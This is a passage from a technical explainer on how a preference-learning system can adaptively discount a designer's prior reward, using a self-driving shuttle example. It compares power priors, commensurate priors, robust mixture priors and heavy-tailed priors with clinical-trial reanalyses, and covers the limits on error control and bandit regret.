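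The drawback is that the method treats its best guess at the power as certain, even when there are few data. Even if the designer were exactly right, at least three of the first five passengers would choose the slower ride about 12% of the time, which would cut the power to about 0.05 or less. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* that atypical new data can distort adaptive weights. A learner could guard against this by waiting for a minimum number of answers before discounting the prior.

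### The commensurate prior

The power prior assumes that the old and new data share one true θ, then counts the old data for less. Brian Hobbs and colleagues' commensurate prior instead allows the two to differ. As Schwartz, Ji and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic borrowing from historical controls via the synthetic prior with covariates*, write it,

new θ ~ N(old θ, τ²)

where θ is the log-odds of a response and τ is the typical size of the difference. (They use σ for this quantity.) If τ is near zero, the old data count almost fully, and if it is large they hardly count.

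For the shuttle, this turns the designer's prior into N(1, 0.25² + τ²), which is the same as raising the original prior to the power 0.25² / (0.25² + τ²). A τ of 0.5 gives a power of 0.2. But τ may be easier to choose than a power, because a designer can check how far off earlier rewards usually were.

If the designer's guesses about θ are usually off by 0.5, the prior is worth at most 1 / (0.197 × 0.5²), or about 20 comparisons, however narrow its declared distribution. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* gives the same kind of limit for trials. In one of its examples, allowing for substantial differences between trials reduced the data from 14 past patients to the equivalent of 7.

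Pocock's method fixes τ in advance, whereas methods that use a commensurate prior usually estimate it. With only one prior reward and one set of answers, the estimate of τ depends heavily on our initial beliefs about it. If we give τ a half-normal distribution (the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero), the shuttle's estimate after 50 comparisons is −0.55 with a scale of 0.25, −0.76 with a scale of 0.5, and −0.87 with a scale of 1.

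### How the methods respond to growing conflict

The table shows how each method's estimate of θ changes with the estimate from the passengers alone, whose standard error is fixed at 0.32. The normalised power prior starts with a uniform distribution over powers, and the commensurate prior uses a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.5.

| Method | Prior's worth if passengers agree exactly | Passengers say 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
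|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prior | 81 comparisons | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.24 | −0.52 |
| Test-then-pool, 5% level | 81 | 0.81 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Fixed power of 0.4 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.39 | −0.21 | −1.42 |
| Normalised power prior | 46 | 0.71 | 0.32 | −0.83 | −2.92 |
| Empirical-Bayes power | 81 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.95 | −2.97 |
| Commensurate prior | 42 | 0.69 | 0.27 | −0.76 | −2.78 |

All the methods except the full prior get the sign right at −1, but the fixed power stays far from the passengers' estimate when the conflict is extreme. The empirical-Bayes power does well here because it keeps the whole prior under agreement and almost none of it under serious conflict. The table doesn't show how much the empirical-Bayes weight would vary between groups of passengers.

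### A leukaemia trial

The choice of method can change the direction of a result. In *Including historical data in the analysis of clinical trials*, van Rosmalen, Dejardin and colleagues (2017) reanalysed a trial of 511 patients that tested whether adding a growth factor to chemotherapy helped people with acute myeloid leukaemia. The Dutch-Belgian group that ran the trial had run four earlier ones with similar control treatments. Van Rosmalen and colleagues excluded the two oldest because care had improved since then, and borrowed controls from the other two.

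Their results are hazard ratios, meaning the death rate with the growth factor divided by the death rate without it. A ratio above 1 means that the death rate was higher with the growth factor.

| Method | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New trial alone | 1.12 | 0.88 to 1.40 |
| Full pooling | 0.94 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Test-then-pool | 0.94 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Fixed power of 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1.16 |
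| Normalised power prior | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.18 |
| Pocock's method | 1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| A version of the commensurate prior | 1.11 | 0.88 to 1.38 |

The new trial alone suggests slight harm, while full pooling suggests a slight benefit. None of the differences is statistically significant, so we don't know which estimate is closer to the truth.

A power of 0.5 moved the estimate more than 80% of the way to full pooling. The two earlier trials had about 1,100 patients in total, so even at half weight they outnumbered the new controls. Halving the weight of a very strong prior reward may likewise have little effect.

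Test-then-pool kept all the old data because its test found no significant difference (p = 0.22). But van Rosmalen and colleagues did find a significant difference when they compared survival across the trials' control groups and adjusted for age (p = 0.035). The choice of test therefore determined whether the old data counted fully or not at all. The normalised power prior gave an imprecise estimate of its weight (the power), which averaged 0.53 with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.97.

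They also simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect but the control groups differed widely. Full pooling produced a false positive in 54% of these trials, and a fixed power of 0.5 did so in 43%. The rate was 17% for the commensurate prior, 10% for the normalised power prior and 5% for test-then-pool. So the commensurate prior was not the safest method in general, although it borrowed the least in the real trial.

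### One weight for a whole reward

Most rewards have several terms, and a single weight discounts all of them. Suppose the shuttle's reward also has a comfort term, and the designer is right about comfort and as confident about it as about speed. Suppose also that the answers are equally informative about both terms. The single empirical-Bayes power for both terms is then about 0.03. This corrects the speed term, but the accurate comfort term now counts for fewer than 3 comparisons instead of 81.

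The opposite happens when many terms are accurate. If 199 terms are accurate and only the speed term is wrong, the accurate terms typically keep the power at about 0.77. The learned reward for speed is then +0.11, so the shuttle speeds up again.

Separate weights can avoid both problems. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) estimates a power for each old study, and Golchi gives each old patient a power that depends on how closely that patient resembles the new ones. For the shuttle, we could give speed and comfort separate powers, but each power would need enough comparisons between rides that differ in that term.

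A neural reward model has no separate terms to weight, but a fixed power is still easy to use because it multiplies μ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the prior reward. Learning the power is much harder because C(α) is an integral over all the model's parameters. Van Rosmalen and colleagues had to develop a new algorithm to calculate C(α) even for their survival model, which had far fewer parameters than a typical neural network.

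## Mixing the designer's prior with a vague one

A mixture prior allows for the possibility that the designer's prior is irrelevant, whereas a single weight keeps some fraction of it. The mixture combines the designer's prior with a much vaguer one and gives each a starting probability. Bayes' rule then moves probability toward whichever prior better predicts people's answers.

Clinical-trial statisticians use this idea in the robust meta-analytic-predictive prior. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues proposed this prior for historical controls in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information* (2014).

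### From eight past trials to one prediction

The eight earlier trials behind the secukinumab study in the previous section included 513 placebo patients. Of these, 127 (25%) responded, but the response rate ranged from 12% in one trial to 37% in another. A ninth trial could easily have a different rate, so it would be a mistake to count all 513 patients as if they belonged to it.

The meta-analytic-predictive approach estimates how much trials differ and then predicts the next one:

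1. Convert each trial's true response rate to log-odds, θ₁ to θ₈.
2. Assume that these values and the new trial's value all come from one normal distribution, N(μ, τ²), where τ is the typical difference between trials.
3. Estimate μ and τ from the eight past results.
4. Work out the distribution of the new trial's value, allowing for the uncertainty in both.

Neuenschwander and colleagues obtain a mean response rate of 26% for the new placebo group, with a 95% interval from 11% to 46%. The 513 past patients provide only about as much information as 36 new ones, because the trials' results differ.

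This prediction can still fail if the new trial differs in a way that none of the old ones did. Schmidli and colleagues therefore add a vague component:

prior = w × informative prior + (1 − w) × vague prior

The starting weight w is the probability that the past data are relevant. After the new results come in, the odds on the informative prior change by a factor:

new odds = w / (1 − w) × m₁ / m₂

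Here m₁ is the probability of the new results under the informative prior, calculated in advance, and m₂ is the same probability under the vague prior. The ratio m₁ / m₂ is called a Bayes factor. Each component updates its own estimate as usual, and the final estimate is the weighted average of the two.

In the actual trial, one of the six placebo patients responded. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this trial to illustrate their software, with a weight of 0.8 on the informative prior. Their version of that prior gives one response in six a probability of 0.33. A uniform prior, which treats every response rate as equally likely, gives it 1/7, or 0.14. The odds in favor of the informative prior therefore rise from 4 to about 9, and its weight from 0.80 to 0.90. If five of the six had responded, the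 probability would have been 0.012 under the informative prior and 0.14 under the uniform one, and the informative prior's weight would have dropped to 0.25.

In Weber and colleagues' analysis, adding the vague component reduces the prior's weight from the equivalent of 36 patients to 25. If the drug raises the response rate from 25% to 60%, the chance of detecting this drops from 87% to 77%. But if the drug does nothing and 75% of both groups respond, far more than in any earlier trial, the trial would wrongly declare success 78% of the time without the vague component and 17% with it.

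### The shuttle with a vague alternative

For the shuttle, we put a weight of 0.8 on the designer's N(1, 0.25²) and 0.2 on N(0, 2²). The second prior is centred on indifference to speed and is worth little more than one comparison. If y is the passengers' own estimate of θ and s its standard error, the Bayes factor is

N(y; 1, 0.25² + s²) / N(y; 0, 2² + s²)

where N(y; m, v) is the height of a normal curve, as before. After 10 comparisons, y is −1 and s² is 0.51. The two heights are in the ratio 0.095, so the odds on the designer's prior fall from 4 to 0.38 and its weight falls to 0.27.

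The table also includes a version with a much wider vague component.

| Comparisons | Estimate, designer's prior alone | Designer's weight, N(0, 2²) as vague part | Estimate | Designer's weight, N(0, 100²) as vague part | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.80 | +0.80 |
| 5 | +0.88 | 0.60 | +0.21 | 0.98 | +0.85 |
| 10 | +0.78 | 0.27 | −0.43 | 0.94 | +0.68 |
| 20 | +0.61 | 0.03 | −0.90 | 0.56 | −0.10 |
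| 50 | +0.24 | 0.0001 | −0.98 | 0.005 | −0.99 |

With the narrower vague component, the estimate has the right sign by the tenth comparison and is close to the truth by the fiftieth. If passengers had agreed exactly with the designer, the weight on the designer's prior after 50 comparisons would have been 0.96. Even if that weight had started at 0.99, the 50 actual comparisons would have reduced it to 0.003.

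The estimate of −0.43 after 10 comparisons is an average that neither component supports. The designer's component is centred on +0.78 and the vague one on −0.89, so the posterior has two peaks with a valley between them. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, measure such a split by dividing the height of the lower peak by the height of the valley, and treat ratios above 2 as a sign of strong separation. The shuttle's ratio is about 3.1. A learner that reports only the average would hide that the question is still open.

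### Why a vaguer alternative can protect the designer's prior

Widening the vague component seems like a cautious choice, since it assumes less about θ. Yet with a standard deviation of 100, the same 10 answers that should discredit the designer raise the designer's weight from 0.80 to 0.94. (These figures use the normal approximation. With the logistic formula itself, the designer's weight after 10 comparisons is about 0.18 with the narrower component and 0.90 with the wider one.)

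When about three in ten passengers choose the faster ride, the designer's prior gains weight because the wide prior predicts this result even worse, and Bayes' rule compares only these two components. Under the wide prior, N(0, 100²), there is a 96% chance that θ is above 5 or below −5, and in either case more than 99% of passengers would make the same choice. So although the wide prior is vague about θ, it implies that passengers will almost certainly be nearly unanimous.

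In the formula, the vague component's height at y is roughly proportional to one over its standard deviation. Making the component 50 times wider therefore multiplies the odds on the designer's prior by almost 50. At a standard deviation of 20,000, the odds would still be even after 50 comparisons. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. As the vague component becomes infinitely wide, the designer's prior gets all the weight, whatever the data.

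In *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) show the effect in a hypothetical trial with 50 new control patients and historical data equivalent to 100 patients. When they set the vague component's variance to 10¹⁰⁰, the historical data kept a weight of 1 no matter how much the new controls differed from it.

### Choosing the width and the weight together

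The usual remedy is to give the vague component as much information as one observation, which statisticians call a unit-information prior. For the shuttle, this means a standard deviation of about 2.3, close to the 2 we used. Weru and colleagues found in simulations with 20 new patients and 15 historical ones that this default isn't always safe. One patient's information still matters when there are only 20 patients, and the vague component's location matters as well as its width.

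A common choice is to centre the vague component on the historical mean. But a normal distribution centred there shifts the estimate toward that mean however wide it is, and the shift grows as the new data move further away. In Weru and colleagues' simulations, the chance of a false positive with this choice eventually rises to 100% as the historical and new data move further apart, even though the informative component has lost all its weight.

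They recommend two ways to prevent this in both testing and estimation. The first keeps the vague component centred on the historical mean but replaces the normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one, such as a Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The second centres a normal component on the mean of the new data, which avoids the pull but uses those data twice and produces two-peaked posteriors more often. They advise choosing the starting weight by how plausible it is that the old and new data agree, then simulating what happens if that judgement is wrong.

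Replacing the fixed weight with a distribution of weights doesn't help. Weru and colleagues cite a proof that this gives the same estimate as fixing the weight at the distribution's mean.

For the shuttle, centring the vague component on indifference is reasonable because it favours neither sign. If it were centred on the designer's value of +1, then after 10 comparisons the designer's weight would be 0.35 instead of 0.27, and the estimate would be −0.24 instead of −0.43.

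Ratta and colleagues disagree with the advice to avoid very wide components. They prove that the paradox arises because people widen the component without changing the starting weight. If we reduce the informative prior's starting odds in proportion to the extra width, it loses weight at the same rate as before. In the shuttle example, with a wide component whose standard deviation is 100, starting the designer's prior at about 0.09 instead of 0.8 would give the same weight of 0.27 after 10 comparisons.

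In their hypothetical trial, a vague component worth one patient with an even starting weight performed almost identically to one worth a sixty-fourth of a patient with a starting weight of 0.11. Both gave about 80% power when old and new controls matched. When the mismatch was implausibly large, however, the first produced false positives 99% of the time and the second about 6%, close to the intended 5%. The second was safer because it was wider and so had less influence of its own.

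A starting weight of 0.09 no longer means that the designer is probably wrong, as most people would assume. Ratta and colleagues therefore suggest asking experts which observed result would leave them evenly split on whether the historical data are relevant, and calculating the weight from the answer. We can reverse this calculation to check the shuttle's prior. With 50 comparisons, a weight of 0.8 and N(0, 2²), the two components are equally credible after the data when the passengers' estimate is almost exactly 0, meaning that half of them chose the faster ride. A designer who would still trust the prior after such a result should start with a higher weight.

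Wang, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, report the same dependence in a redesigned asthma trial that borrows adult results for adolescents. To give the trial the same power and error rate, the starting weight had to be 0.125 with a vague component worth one patient, 0.043 with one worth a tenth of a patient, and 0.0014 with one worth a ten-thousandth. Their alternative removes the choice of width. They divide the Bayes factor by its largest possible value, so that the starting weight becomes an upper limit on the final one. With normal distributions, this gives

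new odds = starting odds × exp(−z²/2)

where z is the gap between prior and data from Box's check. For the shuttle after 10 comparisons, z is −2.6 and the designer's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.11. The drawback is that no amount of agreement can raise the weight above 0.8.

### Setting the starting weight from the data

The self-adapting mixture (SAM) prior, which Peng Yang's group introduced in 2023, also combines an informative component with a vague one but calculates the starting weight from the new data. The analyst first chooses δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The starting odds are then the likelihood of the new data if the old value still holds, divided by their likelihood if the true value is δ higher or lower, whichever fits better.

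For the shuttle, we might set δ to 1, since a drop of that size would mean passengers don't care about speed at all. After 10 comparisons, the data are about 19 times more likely at θ = 0 than at the designer's value of 1. The designer's prior therefore starts with a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.8, and the usual update reduces that weight to 0.005. If passengers had agreed exactly with the designer, the starting weight would have been 0.73 after 10 comparisons and 0.99 after 50.

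SAM reacts faster than a fixed weight because it uses the evidence twice, first to set the weight and then to update it. *From priors to performance* (2026) therefore classifies SAM as an empirical-Bayes procedure, like choosing the power by maximum likelihood in the previous section. Both methods have the same weakness when there are few answers.

A poorly chosen δ can also allow too much borrowing. *A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (2024) compared SAM with its own method in simulated trials with a historical response rate of 30% and a δ of 10 percentage points. SAM had more power when the new controls also responded at 30%, but borrowing pulled its estimates much further off when they didn't. In reward learning, the designer can at least choose δ by deciding how wrong the prior's number would have to be before the shuttle should drive differently.

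### Priors that let go by themselves

A single prior can behave similarly if it has heavy tails, meaning it gives more probability to values far from its centre than a normal distribution does. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces this idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, with formal theory following in the 1970s and a review by O'Hagan and Pericchi in 2012.

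We can see how it works by comparing the pull of each prior, which is the slope of its log density. At a distance d from the centre, a normal prior with standard deviation s₀ pulls with a force of d / s₀², which grows without limit. A Student's t with ν degrees of freedom and the same scale pulls with a force of

(ν + 1) d / (ν s₀² + d²)

The pull of a t prior grows with distance d at first, then peaks and shrinks roughly as 1/d. With three degrees of freedom and the shuttle designer's scale of 0.25, the pull peaks at a distance of 0.43. At a distance of 2, where the passengers' estimate lies, the pull is 1.9, compared with 32 for the normal prior.

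With this t prior, the shuttle's estimate is +0.42 after 10 comparisons and −0.78 after 50. It corrects more slowly than with the mixture, but it is much better than the normal prior's +0.78 and +0.24. If the passengers' estimate had been −3, with the same standard error as at 50 comparisons, the result would have been about −2.9. So at equal precision, the designer's prior has less influence when the conflict is larger.

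Weru and colleagues note that a t distribution is itself a mixture of normal distributions with the same centre and many different widths. The two-component mixture uses only two widths, which makes it easy to calculate and gives the learner a weight that people can monitor.

Meta-analytic-predictive priors usually have heavy tails already, because a few past trials can't rule out a large difference between trials. Weber and colleagues still recommend adding a vague component, because it discounts the prior faster when the data conflict with it. A prior based on a handwritten reward has no past trials behind it, so the designer chooses its tails, and the convenient choice, a normal distribution, has very light ones.

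### A limit on how much a bad prior can cost

A mixture with fixed starting weights comes with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of answers. Let P_D be the probability that the designer's prior gives to the whole sequence, and P_V the probability that the vague prior gives to it. The mixture's probability is

P_mix = 0.8 P_D + 0.2 P_V

Since 0.8 P_D can't be negative, P_mix is at least 0.2 P_V. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

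−ln P_mix ≤ −ln P_V + ln(1/0.2)

The probability P of a sequence of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones, so −ln P is the learner's total cross-entropy loss when it predicts each answer before seeing it. The mixture's total loss can therefore exceed the vague prior's by at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, however wrong the designer's prior is and however many answers come in. Similarly, the mixture's loss can exceed that of the designer's prior by at most ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats.

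| Total loss over 50 comparisons | Passengers dislike speed (θ = −1) | Designer is right (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's prior alone | 42.6 | 29.4 |
| Vague prior alone | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Mixture | 32.7 | 29.5 |

When the designer is wrong, the mixture avoids about 10 nats of loss. When the designer is right, it adds about 0.2 nats of loss and keeps most of the advantage over starting from a vague prior. Even if the designer's prior starts with a weight of 0.99, the mixture's loss can exceed the vague prior's by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, because this limit grows only logarithmically as the weight on the vague prior shrinks.

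The derivation doesn't assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, or even that their answers are honest, so it can't guarantee that the learned reward is correct. For example, if a software error has inverted every label, the mixture will learn to predict the inverted labels, and the learned reward will be backwards.

The limit is also less useful when the vague component predicts poorly. Over the first 10 shuttle comparisons, N(0, 100²) has a total loss of 10.7 nats, while giving each option a probability of 1/2 would yield 6.9. Staying within 1.6 nats of such a poor predictor is therefore of little use, which is another form of Lindley's paradox.

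The starting weight must be fixed before the first answer, so the guarantee doesn't cover a SAM prior that sets its weight from the same answers. It also doesn't cover a completely flat prior on θ, which gives no usable probability for the first answer.

### More than two components

The same argument works with any number of components. If we suspect a sign error, we can add a reversed prior, N(−1, 0.25²). Suppose we give starting weights of 0.7 to the designer's prior, 0.1 to the reversed one and 0.2 to the vague one. After 10 comparisons the weights are 0.11, 0.54 and 0.35, and the estimate is −0.76 instead of −0.43. The reversed component lets the learner reuse the designer's information about the size of the effect while correcting its direction. The mixture's extra loss relative to the reversed prior is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

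A single mixture, like a single power, treats all the terms of a reward alike, so a reward with several terms may need a separate mixture for each. For example, speed and comfort could have independent mixtures, each with a weight of 0.8 on the designer's prior and 0.2 on the vague one. The combination that keeps the designer's prior for comfort but discards it for speed then starts with a probability of 0.16, so the learner loses at most about 1.8 nats by not knowing in advance that this combination was right.

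The weights need adjusting as terms are added. With 200 terms and a weight of 0.8 on each, the combination that discards only one particular term has such a low prior probability that the limit is 46 nats. With a weight of 0.995, meaning each term has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the limit is 6.3 nats. Where the designer has no opinion, a vague prior alone is enough. *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) likewise suggests using only a vague prior for groups of patients without historical data.

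### What "vague" could mean for a neural network

A wide distribution over a neural network's parameters is a poor vague component because it is hard to compute with and can imply extreme predictions, for the same reason that N(0, 100²) does. The formula for the mixture weights needs only each component's predictions, so the vague component can instead be a second reward model that learns from preferences alone.

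For each new pair of behaviours:

1. The prior reward and the second model each give a probability that the person will choose A.
2. The learner records the answer and multiplies the odds on the prior reward by the ratio of the two probabilities for that answer.
3. The second model trains on the answer, and the process repeats.

The weight comes from the same running likelihood ratio that the earlier section on conflict tests used to raise an alarm. The 1.6-nat guarantee holds exactly for any architecture of the second model, as long as that model predicts each answer before training on it. If the models are compared on answers the second one has already trained on, a large network can memorise them and score better than even a perfect prior reward.

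If the second model is a newly initialised network that produces reward differences of around 10, it will be almost certain about every choice and wrong about half of them. The prior reward will then gain weight even if it is bad. Scaling the network's initial outputs close to zero avoids this overconfidence by making its first predictions close to 50%. A simple check is whether the second model's average loss on early answers is much above 0.69 nats, the loss from predicting 50% every time.

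As in the conflict tests, a prior reward that is wrong only in scale would lose to the second model. We can prevent this by fitting the prior's calibration slope to the earlier answers and keeping the slope positive so that it can't reverse the prior.

The agent can choose actions using the average of the two rewards, weighted by their current probabilities. This is the expected reward if both models use the same scale, which they do when each predicts choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. The average is less reliable for behaviours unlike any that people have compared. The weights reflect how well each model predicted choices between the pairs that people saw, and a network trained on 50 answers could assign almost any reward to a manoeuvre that none of those pairs included. If the prior reward has lost nearly all its weight because it was wrong about speed, the low reward it correctly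 gives that manoeuvre will have almost no effect on the average.

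## What adaptive weighting costs

The learners in the previous two sections drop a prior reward when people's answers strongly contradict it and keep most of it when the answers agree. Clinical-trial statisticians have proved that, under one common standard of error, such a learner cannot gain from a good prior without losing something to a bad one. Researchers who study sequential decisions have found similar limits.

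### Why borrowing can't raise power for free

A conventional trial has to limit its false-positive rate, which is the chance of declaring success when the treatment does nothing. Its power is the chance of declaring success when the treatment works. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that borrowing typically can't raise power if the trial must keep strictly to its limit on false positives. Their argument has three steps:

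1. The earlier data are already fixed when the new trial begins. Any borrowing method, however complicated, therefore amounts to a list of new results that count as success.
2. Many common designs have a uniformly most powerful test. Among all the lists that respect the limit on false positives, this test's list has the highest power, whatever the size of the true effect.
3. A borrowing method that respects the limit is using one of those lists, so its power can't be higher.

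The example trial tests a drug in 40 children, and the drug has to beat a 20% response rate. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. The table shows how many children must respond for the trial to succeed under each analysis at its usual threshold.

| Analysis | Responders needed | False-positive rate | Power if 30% of children respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children alone | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
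| Fixed power of 0.5, or a mixture prior | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Empirical-Bayes power, or test-then-pool | 11 | 16% | 69% |

Borrowing raises the power only because it lowers the number of responders required. A trial that ignored the adults and required 11 responders would have the same error rates as the last row. When Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues tightened each method's threshold to bring false positives back below 5%, every method again required 13 responders.

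An adaptive method still has this problem, even though it borrows only when the children resemble the adults. The children's results vary by chance, so even if the drug does nothing for children, 11 or 12 of the 40 will sometimes respond. They then look like the adults, and the method borrows when it shouldn't.

The same thing happens with the shuttle. Suppose it speeds up only if the posterior probability that passengers like speed (θ above 0) is at least 95%. With the designer's normal prior, it speeds up when at least 18 of 50 passengers choose the faster ride. If passengers are indifferent, this happens 98% of the time. To keep that rate below 5%, the threshold must be at least 32 passengers, which is the threshold the shuttle would use without any prior.

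The proof depends on treating the earlier data as fixed. If we instead average over the earlier data that might have occurred, and they come from the same distribution as the new data, borrowing can raise power without adding false positives. Chiam and colleagues likewise distinguish simulations that hold the earlier data fixed from those that generate them afresh each time. Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues consider the second case unrealistic for most trials.

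They still favour borrowing, and think trials that borrow should give up strict control of false positives because a reliable prior makes the final decision more accurate. They argue that we should ask whether we trust the prior rather than whether borrowing would help whatever the truth is.

### Which false positives to control

Kert Viele, a statistician who designs trials, accepts the mathematics but disputes what people conclude from it. In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, Viele argues that the answer depends on what "type 1 error control" means (type 1 errors are false positives). If the goal is fewer false positive conclusions, borrowing historical data for the control group can be the better choice.

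A calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose 100 patients get a new treatment and 100 get the standard one. We pool the second group with 100 historical controls, 65% of whom responded, and run the usual test with a 2.5% false-positive rate. If the new treatment is no better than the standard one, the actual rate depends on how today's patients respond to the standard treatment:

| True response rate | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
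|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives with pooling | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 4.7% | 12% |

If the historical response rate of 65% is still right, pooling reduces the false-positive rate from 2.5% to 1.6%. It also raises the power from 67% to 85% for detecting an improvement to 80%. Strict control of the false-positive rate still rules out pooling, because it requires that rate to stay below 2.5% for every possible response rate, including 75%. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (2025) notes that the false-positive rate in trials of this kind can reach 100%.

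If response rates of 60%, 65% and 70% are equally likely, pooling produces false positives about 2.3% of the time on average, slightly less often than the standard trial. If 55% and 75% are also possible, and all five rates are equally likely, the average rises to 3.9%. Whether pooling reduces false positives therefore depends on how often past data are misleading, and by how much.

Viele uses surgery as an analogy. Patients belong to one of two subtypes that doctors can't tell apart. Operation A has a death rate of 2.5% in both subtypes, while operation B has a death rate of 1.0% in the first and 2.6% in the second. A surgeon who cares only about the worst case will choose A, but B causes fewer deaths unless more than 94% of patients belong to the second subtype. Viele says that we can't avoid judging how likely each subtype is. He objects to solutions in which "the worst thing data can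 do is exist".

This is a good argument for borrowing when we have a track record. A company that has written 50 prior rewards and later measured how wrong each one was can estimate the average error. A designer writing a first reward for a new task has no such record, so the worst case deserves more attention.

### Moderate conflict does the most damage

We can also measure how far the learned reward is from the truth, without using significance tests. The next table gives each method's typical error (root mean square error) for the shuttle after 50 comparisons, at different true values of θ. The standard error of the passengers' own estimate is held at 0.32. The designer's prior is always N(1, 0.25²), and the mixture gives it a weight of 0.8 and N(0, 2²) a weight of 0.2.

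| True θ | No prior | Normal prior | Test-then-pool | Mixture | Chance that the test rejects the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 44% |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 74% |
| −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 99% |
| −1 | 0.32 | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.32 | Over 99.9% |

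As the designer's prior gets further from the truth, the error keeps growing with the normal prior but rises and then falls again with the adaptive methods. A reversed prior adds almost no error to the adaptive methods after 50 answers, because the answers clearly contradict it. These methods do worst when passengers are roughly indifferent to speed, because the answers then often look compatible with the designer's prior even though it is wrong enough to distort the estimate.

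In the worst case, θ = 0, 50 comparisons with the mixture give the same accuracy as about 23 without a prior. When the designer is exactly right, they give the same accuracy as about 240. If every prior were either exactly right or as wrong as in the worst case, the mixture would have a lower mean squared error than ignoring the prior as long as fewer than 39% of priors were wrong.

These losses are compatible with the previous section's guarantee that the mixture's total prediction loss exceeds the vague prior's by at most 1.6 nats. An error of 0.47 in θ barely changes the predicted choices when passengers are close to indifferent, but it can change how the shuttle drives. If passengers mildly dislike speed, with a θ of −0.25, the estimate has the wrong sign 22% of the time when we use the answers alone, 41% with the mixture, and almost always with the normal prior. Test-then-pool matches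 the 22% here because it pools only when the answers already favour speed.

Collecting more answers makes smaller conflicts detectable, so the θ at which test-then-pool does worst moves closer to the designer's value. With 200 comparisons, it does worst when θ is around 0.4, where its typical error is 0.22, compared with 0.16 without a prior. The error is smaller than before, but the learner still wastes almost half of its comparisons.

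### Learners that act while they learn

In the examples so far, the learner collects its answers before acting, but in a bandit problem it learns as it acts. It repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the option whose average reward could plausibly be the highest, so it keeps trying options it knows little about.

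In *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (2024), Cheung and Lyu give the learner old data that may be biased. They prove that no method can outperform UCB run without the old data unless the learner knows an upper limit on the size of the bias.

Suppose a shuttle service picks one of two routes each day, and old records rate route A far above route B. The service can benefit from the records only by trying B less often than it would without them. But it can find out whether the records are right about B only by trying it, so if they are wrong, trying B less often delays the discovery.

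Cheung and Lyu's method, MIN-UCB, requires a number V that the bias can't exceed. For each option, it calculates one upper bound from the new data and another from all the data, with an allowance for V, and uses the smaller. If V is small enough to be informative, MIN-UCB beats UCB.

*Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) shows how small V has to be when a seller learns what prices to charge. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after T customers is at most the smaller of

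d√T and V²T + dT/λ

Here d is the number of features that affect demand, and λ measures how much information the old data contain about the feature combination they cover worst. The first expression is the loss from learning without the old data. In the second, V²T is the loss from the bias and dT/λ is the loss from having limited old data.

The loss from bias grows in proportion to T, while the loss from starting fresh grows only with the square root of T. With one feature and a V of 0.1, the loss from bias alone matches the loss from starting fresh after about 10,000 customers. With a V of 0.5, it does so after only 16. The old data are therefore most useful in short runs and need to be more accurate for long ones.

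Thompson sampling is a Bayesian alternative to UCB. The learner draws a reward function at random from its current beliefs, acts as if that function were true, and updates its beliefs on the result. Liu and Li (2016) studied how its regret depends on p, the probability that the prior gives to the true model. In the simple case they analysed, a bad prior leads to regret of order √(T/p), so reducing p from 1% to 0.01% makes the worst-case regret ten times larger. The learner still recovers eventually as long as p isn't zero.

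Simchowitz and colleagues (2021) compared Thompson sampling under a wrong prior and under the right one. Over H decisions, their total rewards differ by at most about H²ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the priors (0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap). If each decision is worth at most 1, the difference can't exceed H anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 1/H. For 50 decisions and a normal prior as narrow as the shuttle designer's, this means the prior's mean can be off by only about 0.01, so the bound doesn't help with a reversed prior.

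### Which assumptions hold for preferences

A bandit learner has to try an option to learn about it. In preference learning, people can compare simulated rides before any passenger boards, so the learner can still ask about route B when its prior reward is low. Cheung and Lyu's result therefore matters much less here. The result applies again if the learner shows people only clips of its current behaviour, as many methods do, because a bad prior can then keep the relevant behaviour out of the comparisons.

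Designers also rarely have a trustworthy V. They can guess one, but a guess that is too small removes the protection.

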